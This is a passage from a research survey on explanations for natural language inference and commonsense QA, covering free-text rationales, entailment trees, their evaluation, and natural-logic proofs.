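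In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues had a company's in-house annotators explain the same questions again for ECQA. The annotators wrote facts supporting the right answer, facts against each wrong one, and a paragraph combining them. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, with the options outside, park, roof, tree and air. CoS-E's explanation is "A frisbee floats on air." ECQA's starts with what a frisbee is for, then adds that it can be outside or in a park at any time and that the other options are possible only after play.

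ECQA's version is clearly better, and judges who compared explanations from the two datasets preferred ECQA's overall 92 percent of the time. But it still doesn't rule out "outside". A frisbee in play is usually outside, so the fact that it can be outside at other times too only makes "air" more informative. Reasons against wrong options seem harder to write in general. In another check, judges gave full marks to 83 percent of samples for the facts supporting the right answer, but to only 67 percent for the facts against the other options.

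*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* also describes a useful test for emptiness. The researchers turned each question and its answer into a plain statement, then asked raters whether they would use that statement, the dataset's explanation or neither to explain the answer to someone who lacked the background knowledge. For CoS-E, the raters chose neither in 92 of 100 cases. For ECQA, they chose the dataset's explanation in 73 of 100. Anyone judging a rationale can make the same comparison, and the rationale is empty if the plain statement would be just as informative.

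### Explaining before or after the label

A system can choose a label and then explain it, or write the explanation first. Camburu and colleagues tried both orders. In their *predict-then-explain* system, a classifier chose the label and another component wrote a reason for it. The system's accuracy was 84.0 percent, the same as without explanations. But the researchers checked the first 100 test pairs and found that only 35 percent of the explanations for correctly labeled pairs were correct. In this order, the explanation is at least meant for the label the system gave, but it comes too late to affect that label.

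In the *explain-then-predict* system, one model wrote an explanation without being given a label, and a second model chose the label from the explanation alone, so the label had to depend on the explanation. The better of two versions had correct explanations for 64 percent of correctly labeled pairs, but its label accuracy fell to 81.7 percent.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that this guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the first model must work out the label before it can write a reason for it. The reason may therefore still be an afterthought. The wording then reveals the label. Camburu and colleagues found that a model could recover 97 percent of the labels from human explanations alone. An explanation that begins "Just because" probably belongs to a neutral pair, whatever comes next. The second model can therefore recognize the phrasing and ignore the reason, much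 as a model could infer a beer's rating from a coded choice of words.

Rajani and colleagues also generated explanations first, but their second model received the question as well. Accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 64 to 73 percent, so the explanations helped overall. However, any single answer may not depend on its explanation, since the second model can answer from the question alone.

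NILE uses a third design:

1. Three models, each trained on human explanations for one label, write the best case they can for entailment, contradiction and neutral.
2. Another model reads the pair and the three explanations, scores each label and chooses the highest.

A bad argument for a label can also be informative. If the only argument for entailment is that a dog is a cat, the label is probably contradiction. The main benefit of this design is that one can swap the explanations and see whether the label changes. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. Their first version still got at least 88 percent of the labels right, so it was mostly ignoring the explanations. After they trained it to reject mismatched explanations, its accuracy stayed at about 91 percent with the proper explanations but fell to about a third,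 which is chance, with random ones.

This shows that the label depends on the explanations, but not that it depends on their reasoning. An explanation written for a different pair is usually about a different subject, so the model could learn to reject it on that basis alone. A harder test would keep the subject and change only the reasoning.

### Prompting a language model

The easiest method now is to ask a large language model. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 between 8 and 24 examples with correct labels and explanations, followed by a new item with its correct label. Raters compared GPT-3's explanation with the one in the dataset. The table shows their preferences in percent.

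| Dataset | Preferred the human explanation | No preference | Preferred GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

The researchers wrote the explanations in these examples themselves. When they used the datasets' own explanations instead, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation for only 25 percent of the e-SNLI pairs. The choice of examples therefore matters when prompting a model for rationales.

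Generating several explanations with GPT-3 also made it more likely that at least one was acceptable. The three raters unanimously accepted the first explanation for 31.5 percent of the entailment pairs, and at least one of five for 51.2 percent. The researchers then trained a small model on the raters' judgments to select acceptable explanations.

These results measure how well a model argues for a label it was given. GPT-3 could write competitive explanations even when it had predicted a different label itself, so a good explanation did not show that it would have given that answer. It is also unclear whether raters were rewarding substance. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with whether an explanation added new information (0.05) and correlated somewhat more with its grammar (0.31).

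### Empty, formulaic and contradictory reasons

One example Camburu and colleagues chose to illustrate e-SNLI has the premise that a man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck and the hypothesis that he is touching a truck. The explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." This is very close to "[premise] implies [hypothesis]", one of the templates they filtered out. It restates the pair without explaining why the man would be touching the truck, though someone can lean over a truck without touching it.

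An explanation can follow a template and still be good, as long as the words that fill the template make a true and relevant claim. The explanation about the man with the stick also uses "implies", but it adds the step that holding a stick uses one's hands. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that e-SNLI's explanations still largely follow 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y", even after the filtering, and argue that this can be natural for the task. They seem to be right, since many entailments hold because one thing is a kind of another, and there are few ways to say that.

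Models can learn the form of an explanation without learning to give a sensible reason. In one example, the premise was that three firefighters were coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis was that they were putting out a fire inside a subway station. The predict-then-explain system labeled the pair a contradiction, explaining that the firefighters could not be "putting out a fire station and putting out a fire" at the same time.

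Some faults are invisible in a single rationale. In *Make Up Your Mind!* (2020), Camburu and others looked for inputs that make a model's explanations contradict each other, and Kumar and Talukdar cite it as evidence that the explain-then-predict system tends to be inconsistent. Here is an invented example, with the premise that a woman is waiting at a bus stop:

- Hypothesis: The woman is outdoors. Label: entailment. Explanation: Bus stops are always outdoors.
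- Hypothesis: The woman is inside a building. Label: neutral. Explanation: Some bus stops are inside buildings.

A reader who saw only one of these explanations might accept it. Together they show that the model is inconsistent about bus stops and that at least one explanation is false. A practical check is to ask about the opposite hypothesis and compare the explanations.

### When reasonable people choose different labels

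So far each pair has had one correct label, but sometimes people disagree for good reasons. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, discuss a premise in which an author begins with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Of eight annotators from two datasets, four chose neutral and four chose contradiction.

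The case for neutral is that the premise contains no judgement of the hunches. The best case for contradiction is that someone planning to write about a subject probably knows enough to form sensible opinions about it. Both reasons are sound. They differ only in how much a reader may assume about authors, and the usual standard, what a typical person would infer, doesn't settle that. Neutral seems the safer choice, since many authors start from bad hunches.

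The other three reasons for contradiction are weaker:

| Annotator's reason, in brief | Problem |
|---|---|
| The premise does not state that the hunches were unrealistic | This supports neutral |
| The hunches could be realistic, because the author provides potential evidence | "Could be" also supports neutral |
| The author gave evidence for the hunches | The author only considered what would count as evidence |

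The labels alone show an even split. The reasons show one real disagreement and three probable mistakes.

People also differ in their reasons when they agree on the label. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts reasons for entailment labels into eight kinds. Six rely on the text:

- two expressions refer to the same thing
- the sentences differ only in structure
- the words are related in meaning
- the text implies more than its literal meaning
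- the premise doesn't mention something
- the two sentences conflict logically

The other two rely on knowledge of the world, either facts (fire is hot) or expectations and customs (people in some cultures don't wear white to a funeral).

The researchers classified the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI pairs by the kind of reason they gave. Each pair had three human explanations of the same label. The explanations included more than one kind of reason for 61 percent of all pairs and 78 percent of entailment pairs. Highlights alone would not show some of this variety. For one pair, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top", but one reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A single annotator did the main classification, but a second agreed closely on a separate sample (a kappa of 0.86).

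Hong and colleagues applied the same categories to two datasets in which people both chose labels and explained them. LiveNLI has 122 pairs with at least ten annotators each, and VariErr has 500 pairs with four annotators each. In a comparison of four annotators per dataset, all four chose the same label for 22 percent of the LiveNLI pairs and 44 percent of the VariErr pairs. Even when all four agreed on the label, any two of them gave the same kind of reason only 62 percent of the time in LiveNLI and 76 percent in VariErr.

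Some of this variation comes from annotators' personal habits, so a gold explanation partly reflects who wrote it. In LiveNLI, one annotator relied on expectations about the world in 54 percent of explanations and another in 16 percent.

### How newer models' reasons compare

*LiTEx* also compares human explanations with those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3.3-70B. In one example, the premise describes a person working outside "with a pile of coconuts on the ground", and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One human explanation is that "with" the pile implies "near" it. One GPT-4o explanation is that nothing indicates any significant distance between the person and the coconuts. This is a poor reason for entailment, because a hypothesis doesn't follow from a lack of evidence against it.

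The researchers plotted the explanations so that similar ones were close together, then checked whether any human explanation fell within the area spanned by the model's. Given only the pair and its label, GPT-4o covered at least one human explanation for 22 percent of pairs. When the prompt included the eight categories, it did so for 56 percent. This suggests that models can give a wider range of reasons when asked. But asking for different kinds of reason spreads the explanations out, which raises coverage even if the extra ones are bad.

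*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) compared explanations from four Llama and Qwen models with the human explanations in VariErr. The models' explanations averaged 16 to 22 words, and the human ones averaged 14. Different people's explanations of the same label had an average similarity of 0.53. Each model's explanations averaged 0.53 to 0.60 with one another, but only 0.45 to 0.52 with the human ones. So the models tended to repeat themselves slightly more than people repeated each other, and their reasons differed somewhat from the human ones. These two studies measure resemblance, so they can't show whose reasons are better, and all the models they tested date from 2024.

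### Using written reasons to find annotation errors

The three weak reasons about the hunches suggest a way to separate mistakes from real disagreement. In VariErr, annotators explained their labels and later judged whether the explanations were valid. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted their own reasons for it.

This takes two rounds of expert work, which EVADE tries to hand over to the models:

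1. A model writes explanations for each of the three labels, or declines if it can't justify one.
2. The model scores each explanation from 0 to 1 for how well it supports its label.
3. If all the explanations for a label score below a threshold, the label counts as an error.

The models almost never declined to justify a label. They justified 2.9 to 3.0 labels per pair, while people justified 1.8. Three of the four models gave explanations an average score of at least 0.8 when scoring them one at a time. Average scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when a model could see its other explanations for the same pair. A persuasive rationale is therefore weak evidence for its label. As with quoted sentences, it helps to see the rationales for the other labels too.

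To test the method, Zuo and colleagues ranked VariErr's labels from most to least suspicious and compared the ranking with the errors the human annotators had found in their own work. They measured average precision, which is higher when the real errors are nearer the top. The best setup, a 70-billion-parameter Llama given all four models' explanations, scored 26.8, compared with 22.8 for an older automatic method and 14.7 for a random order. None of the other 11 setups beat the older method.

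They also removed the suspected errors from VariErr, trained two small models on the remaining data, and tested how well these predicted the labels that 100 people had given to other pairs. Removing them raised F1 in all 24 tests compared with removing nothing, whereas removing the errors that people had found lowered it. This supports the claim that EVADE's deletions are more useful than the human ones. But removing EVADE's suspected errors also moved the predicted label distribution further from the real one in 23 of the 24 tests, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to preserve real disagreement. EVADE's verdicts seem best suited to choosing which labels a person should check again.

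### Scoring free prose

Comparing a rationale with one gold text is unfair if people give different good reasons for the same label. It can also give wrong rationales high scores. BLEU, a common overlap score, measures how many short sequences of words a text shares with its references. Camburu and colleagues scored the third human explanation of each e-SNLI test pair against the other two and got 22.5. The predict-then-explain system scored 22.4 against the same two, although most of its explanations that they checked by hand were wrong. The better explain-then-predict system scored 27.6, although over a third of its checked explanations were wrong.

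The firefighter pair shows how this can happen. Another system correctly chose neutral, but explained that firemen who "are putting out of a subway station" need not be putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues point out that only one of the explanation's 20 words is wrong. Writing "putting out" instead of "coming out" turns a correct explanation into nonsense, but barely lowers a score that counts matching words. The two explanations about the tank top, by contrast, share few words, so either would score badly against the other.

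One remedy, used in both *LiTEx* and R4C, is to score an explanation against the closest of several gold explanations, but a good reason that no annotator thought of still scores badly. Another is to compare meanings instead of words, by using a model to turn each text into numbers and measuring how close they are. Aggarwal and colleagues chose such a measure for ECQA because it agreed well with human judgements, but it can still miss a small change that reverses the meaning.

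Rubrics are more flexible, but they may not measure whether an explanation is true. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) includes a five-point scale for how human-like an explanation is, based on its style, coherence and emphasis, so a false explanation in a natural style could get full marks on it.

Most of the studies above therefore rely on human judgement at some point. Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters judge seven things, including whether an explanation was true, supported the label, added new information and contained the right amount of it. The raters' agreement was modest, at 0.48 for commonsense questions and 0.31 for entailment on a scale where 1 is perfect. These ratings don't establish whether the explanations inform a reader who doesn't already know the label.

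Camburu and colleagues used a more specific grading method, listing the points an explanation needed to make and giving credit for each. In one example, the premise is that three young men in hoods stand in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods are posing for a picture. One system explained only that young men are people. It scored a third because it made just one of the three points needed, the easiest one.

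## Building an entailment tree

Readers can check each step of an entailment tree separately, which they can't do with a free-text rationale. Most research on building these trees uses EntailmentBank, a dataset of school science questions from Dalvi and colleagues.

### From question to tree

One EntailmentBank question describes a student who leaves a bar of chocolate in the sun on a hot day, and asks what property changes as the chocolate melts. The answer is its shape. Building the tree takes four steps:

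1. Turn the question and answer into one statement, the *hypothesis*. Here it is "the shape of chocolate changes when the chocolate melts".
2. Pick known facts that bear on it.
3. Combine two or three of them into an intermediate conclusion.
4. Keep combining facts and conclusions until the hypothesis follows.

In slightly simplified form, the facts for this question are:

- sent1: Chocolate is usually a solid.
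- sent2: Matter in the solid phase has definite shape.
- sent3: Melting means changing from a solid to a liquid.
- sent4: Matter in the liquid phase has variable shape.

A language model produces text from left to right, so Dalvi and colleagues write each tree as a single line, starting from the leaves:

sent1 & sent2 -> int1: solid chocolate has a definite shape; sent3 & sent4 -> int2: melted chocolate has a variable shape; int1 & int2 -> hypot

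The labels "sent", "int" and "hypot" stand for a given sentence, an intermediate conclusion and the hypothesis. The model writes out only the intermediate conclusions, because its input already contains everything else.

Three trained student annotators built the dataset's trees. For each question, a program showed them facts likely to be relevant, mostly from WorldTree, and they could add any that were missing. They usually started with the leaves and worked upward, and a different annotator then reviewed each step. The 1,840 trees took about 600 hours of paid work.

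The trees contain 5,881 steps. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps, so the chocolate tree above, with seven nodes and three steps, is close to the average. Half of the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17.

Many steps replace a general term with a particular one. For example, light reflects off reflective objects and a mirror is a reflective object, so light reflects off a mirror. About a third of the steps apply a rule from the subject area, such as the rule that two species with similar characteristics may share an ancestor. Rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics, so the conclusion is only that they might share an ancestor.

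### Three tasks and four scores

Dalvi and colleagues set three tasks. In each, the system receives the question, the correct answer and the hypothesis, so it explains a known answer rather than finding one. The tasks differ in how much help the system gets with the facts. The last column gives results for their system, EntailmentWriter, which used an 11-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Facts the system receives | Trees fully correct in 2021 |
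|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the leaves of the gold tree | 35.3% |
| 2 | The gold leaves and 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences | 25.6% |
| 3 | The whole collection of facts | 2.9% |

Four scores compare a tree with the gold one:

- *Leaves*: did the system choose the right facts?
- *Steps*: does each step combine exactly the same premises as a gold step?
- *Intermediates*: is each intermediate conclusion close enough in meaning to the gold one, according to a model called BLEURT?
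- *Overall*: is everything above correct? A single error gives a score of zero.

The first three use F1. Before scoring, a program pairs each intermediate conclusion with the gold conclusion that has the most similar set of leaves beneath it, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the score.

Suppose a system builds this tree for the chocolate question:

sent1 & sent2 -> int1: solid chocolate has a definite shape; int1 & sent3 & sent4 -> hypot

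The tree's leaves score 1. One of its two steps matches one of the three gold steps, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and the step F1 is 0.4. Its only intermediate conclusion is correct, but the gold tree has two, so the F1 for intermediate conclusions is 0.67. The overall score is zero, even though the tree is a sound argument that only combines two of the gold tree's steps into one.

Matching to gold often rejects valid trees. When Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 Task 1 trees themselves, they accepted 58 percent, whereas matching to gold accepts only about 36 percent of Task 1 trees. The sample is small, so the gap could easily be ten points wider or narrower, but it is too large to ignore. Their model's tree for the chocolate question was valid and had exactly the gold leaves, but it scored zero for steps because it arranged the leaves differently.

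The scores can also be too high. On 300 hand-scored examples, BLEURT had a specificity of 0.80, so it accepted about a fifth of the conclusions it should have rejected.

The model also made many real errors. About half of the imperfect trees that Dalvi and colleagues examined had a missing or wrong leaf. Others had the right leaves but combined them incorrectly. For example, the answer to one question was that you can't see someone in a dark room, but the model combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside.

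Long trees were the hardest. On Task 2, the model got 79 percent of one-step trees fully correct but none of those with five or more steps. About four-fifths of its fully correct trees had just one step, which makes them little more than short evidence chains.

### All at once or step by step

EntailmentWriter writes the whole tree in one pass, so it can't check a conclusion before building on it. A step-by-step system chooses a few premises, writes their conclusion, adds it to the available facts and chooses again. *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares several systems by the percentage of trees that fully match the gold ones. All the systems in the table except GPT-4 use the same small language model, so EntailmentWriter's figures are slightly lower than before.

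| System | How it builds the tree | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter | All at once | 34.4 | 23.2 | 2.4 |
| IRGR | Step by step, searching for facts as it goes | 32.4 | 21.8 | 11.5 |
| NLProofS | Step by step, with a model that checks each step | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |
| SEER | Step by step, trained with rewards | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted in three different ways | – | – | 10.5–11.0 |

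IRGR does no better than EntailmentWriter when given the right facts, but far better when it has to find them. This suggests that much of the difficulty of Task 3 comes from finding the facts. In 2021, EntailmentWriter's single search found only 66 percent of the necessary leaves on average.

SEER's small lead over GPT-4 is weak evidence that it builds better arguments. In training, SEER receives a reward of 1 for a step that matches the gold tree, −0.5 for one that the final tree doesn't use and −1 for any other. It therefore learns the annotators' habits, while GPT-4 didn't have this training. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 answered 94 percent correctly but matched the gold reasoning for only 10 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatches to invented statements. It seems more likely that many of GPT-4's solutions were valid but arranged differently from the gold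 ones, since a model could hardly get so many answers right with mostly faulty reasoning.

GPT-4 also did worse on deeper trees. In *Exploring the Role of Reasoning Structures for Constructing Proofs*, Zheng, Malon and colleagues (2024) had it build trees step by step after seeing examples whose trees had a similar shape. This raised the F1 for steps to 0.181, from 0.128 with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. But for trees with several branches, the score fell from 0.151 at a depth of three to 0.007 at a depth of five.

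Results for newer models come from a different task. In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the introductions of 70 scientific articles and asked for a tree of the reasoning behind each article's main idea, with every step labeled as deduction, induction (generalizing from cases) or abduction (inferring an explanation). The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, got 41.4 percent of its steps right, and its correct steps covered 54 percent of the articles' key concepts. Claude Opus 4 covered 70 percent, but only 24 percent of its steps were right.

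These figures are not comparable with EntailmentBank scores. Scientific articles leave much of their reasoning unstated, and a step with an invalid combination of labels counted as wrong even if its content was sensible. But the three models that judged the results by vote did not require a match with a gold tree, so unusual but valid arrangements don't explain the low accuracy. All ten models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

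### Searching backward from the hypothesis

One can also start at the top of the tree and ask what would have to be true for the hypothesis to follow. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, use this method to answer multiple-choice questions. Their system turns each option into a hypothesis and then works as follows:

1. A language model scores, from 0 to 1, how confident it is that the hypothesis is true.
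2. It generates several sets of premises that might entail the hypothesis.
3. It scores the truth of each premise and, separately, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The product of these scores is the score of the proof.
4. If the best proof scores higher than the hypothesis did on its own, the system keeps it and treats each premise as a new hypothesis. Otherwise, it stops there.

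The system answers with the option that has the highest final score. In one example, the model had low confidence in the hypothesis that a suit of armor conducts electricity, but high confidence in the premises that armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. To use invented figures, if it scored the hypothesis 0.6, the premises 0.98 and 0.97, and the inference 0.95, the proof would score 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The system would keep the proof because 0.90 is higher than 0.6.

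On two sets of science questions, this method was about as accurate as asking the same model directly, at roughly 75 percent. Judges found that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70 percent of Entailer's explanations, compared with 34 percent for an earlier system that wrote explanations without checking them. The judges worked at the researchers' institute and saw only one-step proofs of correct answers.

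Tafjord and colleagues call these proofs "faithful", meaning that the answer follows from the proof, which is closer to validity. The proofs are also faithful in the usual sense up to a point, because their scores determine which option the system picks. But a proof doesn't explain why the model gave a premise a score of 0.98, and the reason could be a shortcut.

The premises are also only statements that the model rates as true, and they can be false. In one wrong answer, the system's explanation was that a lack of water forces desert plants to grow closer together. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) therefore lets a branch end only at a statement supported by a trusted collection of facts or by the question itself. It first looks for a fact that entails the hypothesis. If it finds none, it generates pairs of premises, discards those that fail its checks and tries to prove the rest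 in the same way. A tree's score is the lowest score among its parts.

Grounding makes the search much harder, because the system can't use a true premise that isn't in the collection. NELLIE has to try hundreds or thousands of premise pairs, while Entailer tries at most a couple of dozen. Even so, NELLIE answered 71.4 percent of EntailmentBank's questions correctly. A version of Entailer built on the same model got 48.7 percent, and one built on a model almost four times as large got 73.2 percent.

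Weir and colleagues inspected 50 of NELLIE's trees for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. In one tree for a false statement, NELLIE concludes that planting a tree will harm an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can harm an ecosystem. Both leaves are true and come from the collection, but the step is wrong because what can be true of human activity need not be true of every human activity. The system's checks should have rejected this step, so the quality of the trees depends on how well a system can judge a single step.

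### Judging a single step

People find this hard too. If annotators only have to say whether a conclusion follows, each must decide how much an argument may leave unsaid. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, replace that one question with several, taken mostly from a branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments. Their protocol, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), has annotators score each premise from 1 to 5 on three points:

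- *Relevance*: does the truth of the premise make a difference to the conclusion? "Birds have wings" is more relevant to "birds can fly" than "the earth has oxygen" is.
- *Acceptability*: is the premise true, or would the reader accept it? Annotators scored this only for science questions, because few people know, say, an actor's year of birth.
- *Redundancy*: does the premise add anything to the others? Here 5 means that it is entirely new.

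They then score the whole step from 1 to 5 for *argument sufficiency*, which is whether the premises together give enough reason to believe the conclusion. More than 30 conditions limit this score. For example, a step can get at most 2 if it has a logical error or a premise that merely restates the conclusion. A step that leaves out a fact can get at most 4 if a ten-year-old would fill it in, and at most 3 otherwise. A step passes if it scores 4 or 5.

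One of the examples in the paper is a question about which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The options are folding, erosion, deposition and sedimentation, and the hypothesis is that erosion best explains it. A model proposed three premises:

| Premise | Acceptability | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider | 5 | 5 | 5 |
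| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The Grand Canyon is a landscape | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The premises are all true, but the step scores only 2 for argument sufficiency because nothing connects erosion with becoming *wider*. Deposition can also change a landscape, so similar premises would support a wrong option equally well. The annotation isn't entirely consistent, since its written comment calls the third premise redundant but its redundancy score is 5. This doesn't affect the verdict, because another condition limits a step to 2 if its conclusion assumes an effect with no direct link to the cause.

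A better step would have two premises, that erosion wears away the canyon's walls and that a canyon becomes wider when its walls wear away. Neither shows that erosion is the *best* explanation, but under the protocol, annotators should ignore "best" when the premises don't mention the other options.

Argument sufficiency differs from evidence sufficiency, which means that a model produces the same answer from the selected text alone. Given just the three original premises, a model would very probably still choose erosion, because the premises mention no other process and the model may have learned the answer in training. The evidence would then be sufficient for the model, even though the argument is not sufficient for a reader.

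### How often steps pass

Weir and colleagues applied the protocol to about 1,000 steps that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had proposed for science and HotpotQA questions. Only 27 percent passed. Almost half had at least one premise of little relevance, and 36 percent had a redundant premise.

The pass rate is low partly by design, because some of the hypotheses were wrong answers. For the science questions, no step supporting a wrong answer could pass, since a false conclusion can't validly follow from true premises. The models would have done better on correct answers alone, but a system that accepts whatever a model proposes will still build many bad trees.

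Agreement between annotators also improved. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 for two earlier datasets of the same kind. The protocol probably explains much of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it, since the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had worked out the conditions together, whereas crowdworkers labeled the steps for Entailer. An alpha of 0.53 is still modest for people with such detailed instructions.

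Automatic judges are further behind. GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to check every step in a search, so Weir and colleagues had it score thousands of steps under the protocol and trained a much smaller model on those scores. On science questions, the small model was the most precise judge they tested, but only 68 percent of the steps it accepted were good, and it missed 43 percent of the good ones. If each step in a three-step tree had an independent 68 percent chance of being good, only about 31 percent of such trees would contain only good steps. A long search may make this worse, because the more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is to find a bad one that the judge accepts.

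The small model was still useful. Weir and colleagues built it into TREEWISE, a successor to NELLIE that can also search Wikipedia. For each hypothesis, TREEWISE retrieves passages, draws inferences from them, generates about 40 sets of premises and discards those that its judges reject. With WorldTree's facts, it answered 79.2 percent of EntailmentBank's questions correctly, compared with 72.8 percent when its judges lacked the new training. Simpler systems used the new training to choose among five attempts. Those that built trees all at once scored 68.7 percent, and those that built them step by step scored 66.4 percent. On HotpotQA, TREEWISE's lead was only about three points.

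TREEWISE's trees also received higher scores, but these are less convincing. GPT-4 scored each step under the protocol, and each tree received the score of its worst step. Since GPT-4 had also supplied the training verdicts, the system may have partly learned to produce steps that GPT-4 rates highly. This problem doesn't affect the gain in accuracy.

More recent work also uses models to judge explanations. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) prompts a model to choose which of two explanations better justifies the same answer, based on whether the facts come from the problem, the inferences are valid and there are no gaps. It also instructs the model to ignore length, which is sensible for trees because the same argument can be divided into few steps or many.

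### Facts that many trees share

Checking trees one by one is slow, but trees on the same topic often use the same facts. *From Models to Microtheories* (Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2024) collects these facts into a *microtheory*, a short list of general statements about a topic. A physics microtheory might include "the force acting on an object equals mass times acceleration".

The researchers had GPT-4 write facts that would support the answers to 854 science questions, which produced over 20,000 statements. Removing repetitions left 8,722. TREEWISE then built trees from these, and the researchers kept the facts that contributed most across the trees. 800 facts were enough to support the 744 answers for which TREEWISE had found a tree.

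On new questions, adding the full set of facts to Wikipedia increased the share of correct answers that TREEWISE could support from 84 to 92 percent, and its accuracy from 69 to 78 percent. A microtheory of 1,000 facts raised accuracy to 73 percent. The method suits medicine less well, because medical exam questions often depend on details of particular diseases. Weir and colleagues estimate that a science collection would need about 940 training questions to contain a key fact for 90 percent of new questions, while a medical collection would need almost 9,000.

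A tree that rests on a microtheory is grounded only in statements that a model wrote. But a person could check a list of 1,000 facts, and each correction would apply to every tree that uses the corrected fact.

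## Using formal logic to explain and check an inference

An entailment tree shows which facts lead to a conclusion, but it doesn't explain why any single step holds. Abzianidze (2023) points out in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* that each step is another small entailment problem with no explanation of its own. Formal logic supplies this explanation by requiring every step to follow a stated rule. Some systems reach their label through such steps, so the steps are the explanation. Other systems use logic to check a prose explanation written by a person or a model.

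### Natural logic

Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, give a simple example of entailment: a blonde woman is walking, so a person is walking. *Natural logic* derives the conclusion by editing the sentence, without translating it into symbols:

1. A blonde woman is walking.
2. A woman is walking. (Delete "blonde", because every blonde woman is a woman.)
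3. A person is walking. (Replace "woman" with "person", because every woman is a person.)

Both edits make the description more general, which preserves truth in this sentence but not in every sentence. "No woman is walking" does not entail "No person is walking", though the reverse holds. A position in a sentence is *upward monotone* if replacing the word there with a more general one never makes a true sentence false. It is *downward monotone* if the same is true of a more specific word. Negation creates downward monotone positions. "Every" creates one of each, as *LangPro* (2017) notes. Its noun can become more specific and its verb more general, so "Every person is walking" entails "Every woman is moving".

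Contradictions need further relations, because words can also exclude each other. The usual version of natural logic, which MacCartney and Manning published in 2009, has seven relations. *NatLogAttack* (2023) maps them onto the three entailment labels as follows (the examples were invented for this report).

| Relation | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Kim bought a couch | Kim bought a sofa | Entailment |
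| Hypothesis more general | Kim is a woman | Kim is a person | Entailment |
| Hypothesis more specific | Kim is a person | Kim is a woman | Neutral |
| Exactly one is true | Kim is asleep | Kim is not asleep | Contradiction |
| At most one is true | Rex is a cat | Rex is a dog | Contradiction |
| At least one is true | Rex is an animal | Rex is not a cat | Neutral |
| None of these | Kim is tall | Kim is hungry | Neutral |

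A proof with several edits combines the logical relations that the edits produce. *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020) gives an example that starts from "All animals outside are eating" and ends at "All cats outside are playing". Replacing "animals" with "cats" after "all" preserves truth, so all the cats outside are eating. Eating and playing exclude each other, so the two sentences are contradictory. This explanation makes its assumptions easy to find. One is that a cat can't play while it eats. Another is that there is at least one cat outside, since otherwise both sentences about cats would be true in formal logic.

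Natural logic suits many everyday sentence pairs. Valentino and colleagues observe that most of the entailment pairs in their e-SNLI sample depend on replacing one word with another, such as "violin" with "instrument".

### Proofs as structured explanations

Abzianidze proposes using the proofs of LangPro, a theorem prover based on natural logic, as explanations for existing entailment datasets. LangPro looks for a counterexample. To prove an entailment, it supposes that the premise is true and the hypothesis false, then works through every way in which that could happen. In one example, the premise is that the drugs that slow down or halt Alzheimer's disease work best when given early. The hypothesis is that Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs. In words, the proof is:

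1. Suppose that the premise is true but no drug treats Alzheimer's disease.
2. According to the premise, there is a drug that slows down or halts the disease.
3. If it slows down the disease, it treats it, which contradicts step 1.
4. If it halts the disease, it also treats it, which again contradicts step 1.
5. There is no other possibility, so the hypothesis follows.

Highlighting "slow down", "halt" and "treated" would show which words matter, but not that "or" creates two cases and that the conclusion has to hold in both. The proof also lets a critic dispute specific steps. For example, someone could dispute steps 3 and 4 by objecting that a drug treats nobody until a doctor prescribes it.

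Abzianidze suggests four levels of detail for such explanations:

- only the relations between words (slowing down a disease is treating it)
- these relations and a list of the rules used
- the tree of cases without the names of the rules
- the whole proof

At every level, the words in the explanation come from the premise and hypothesis. This makes explanations easier for a program to compare than free prose, in which two good explanations may share few words.

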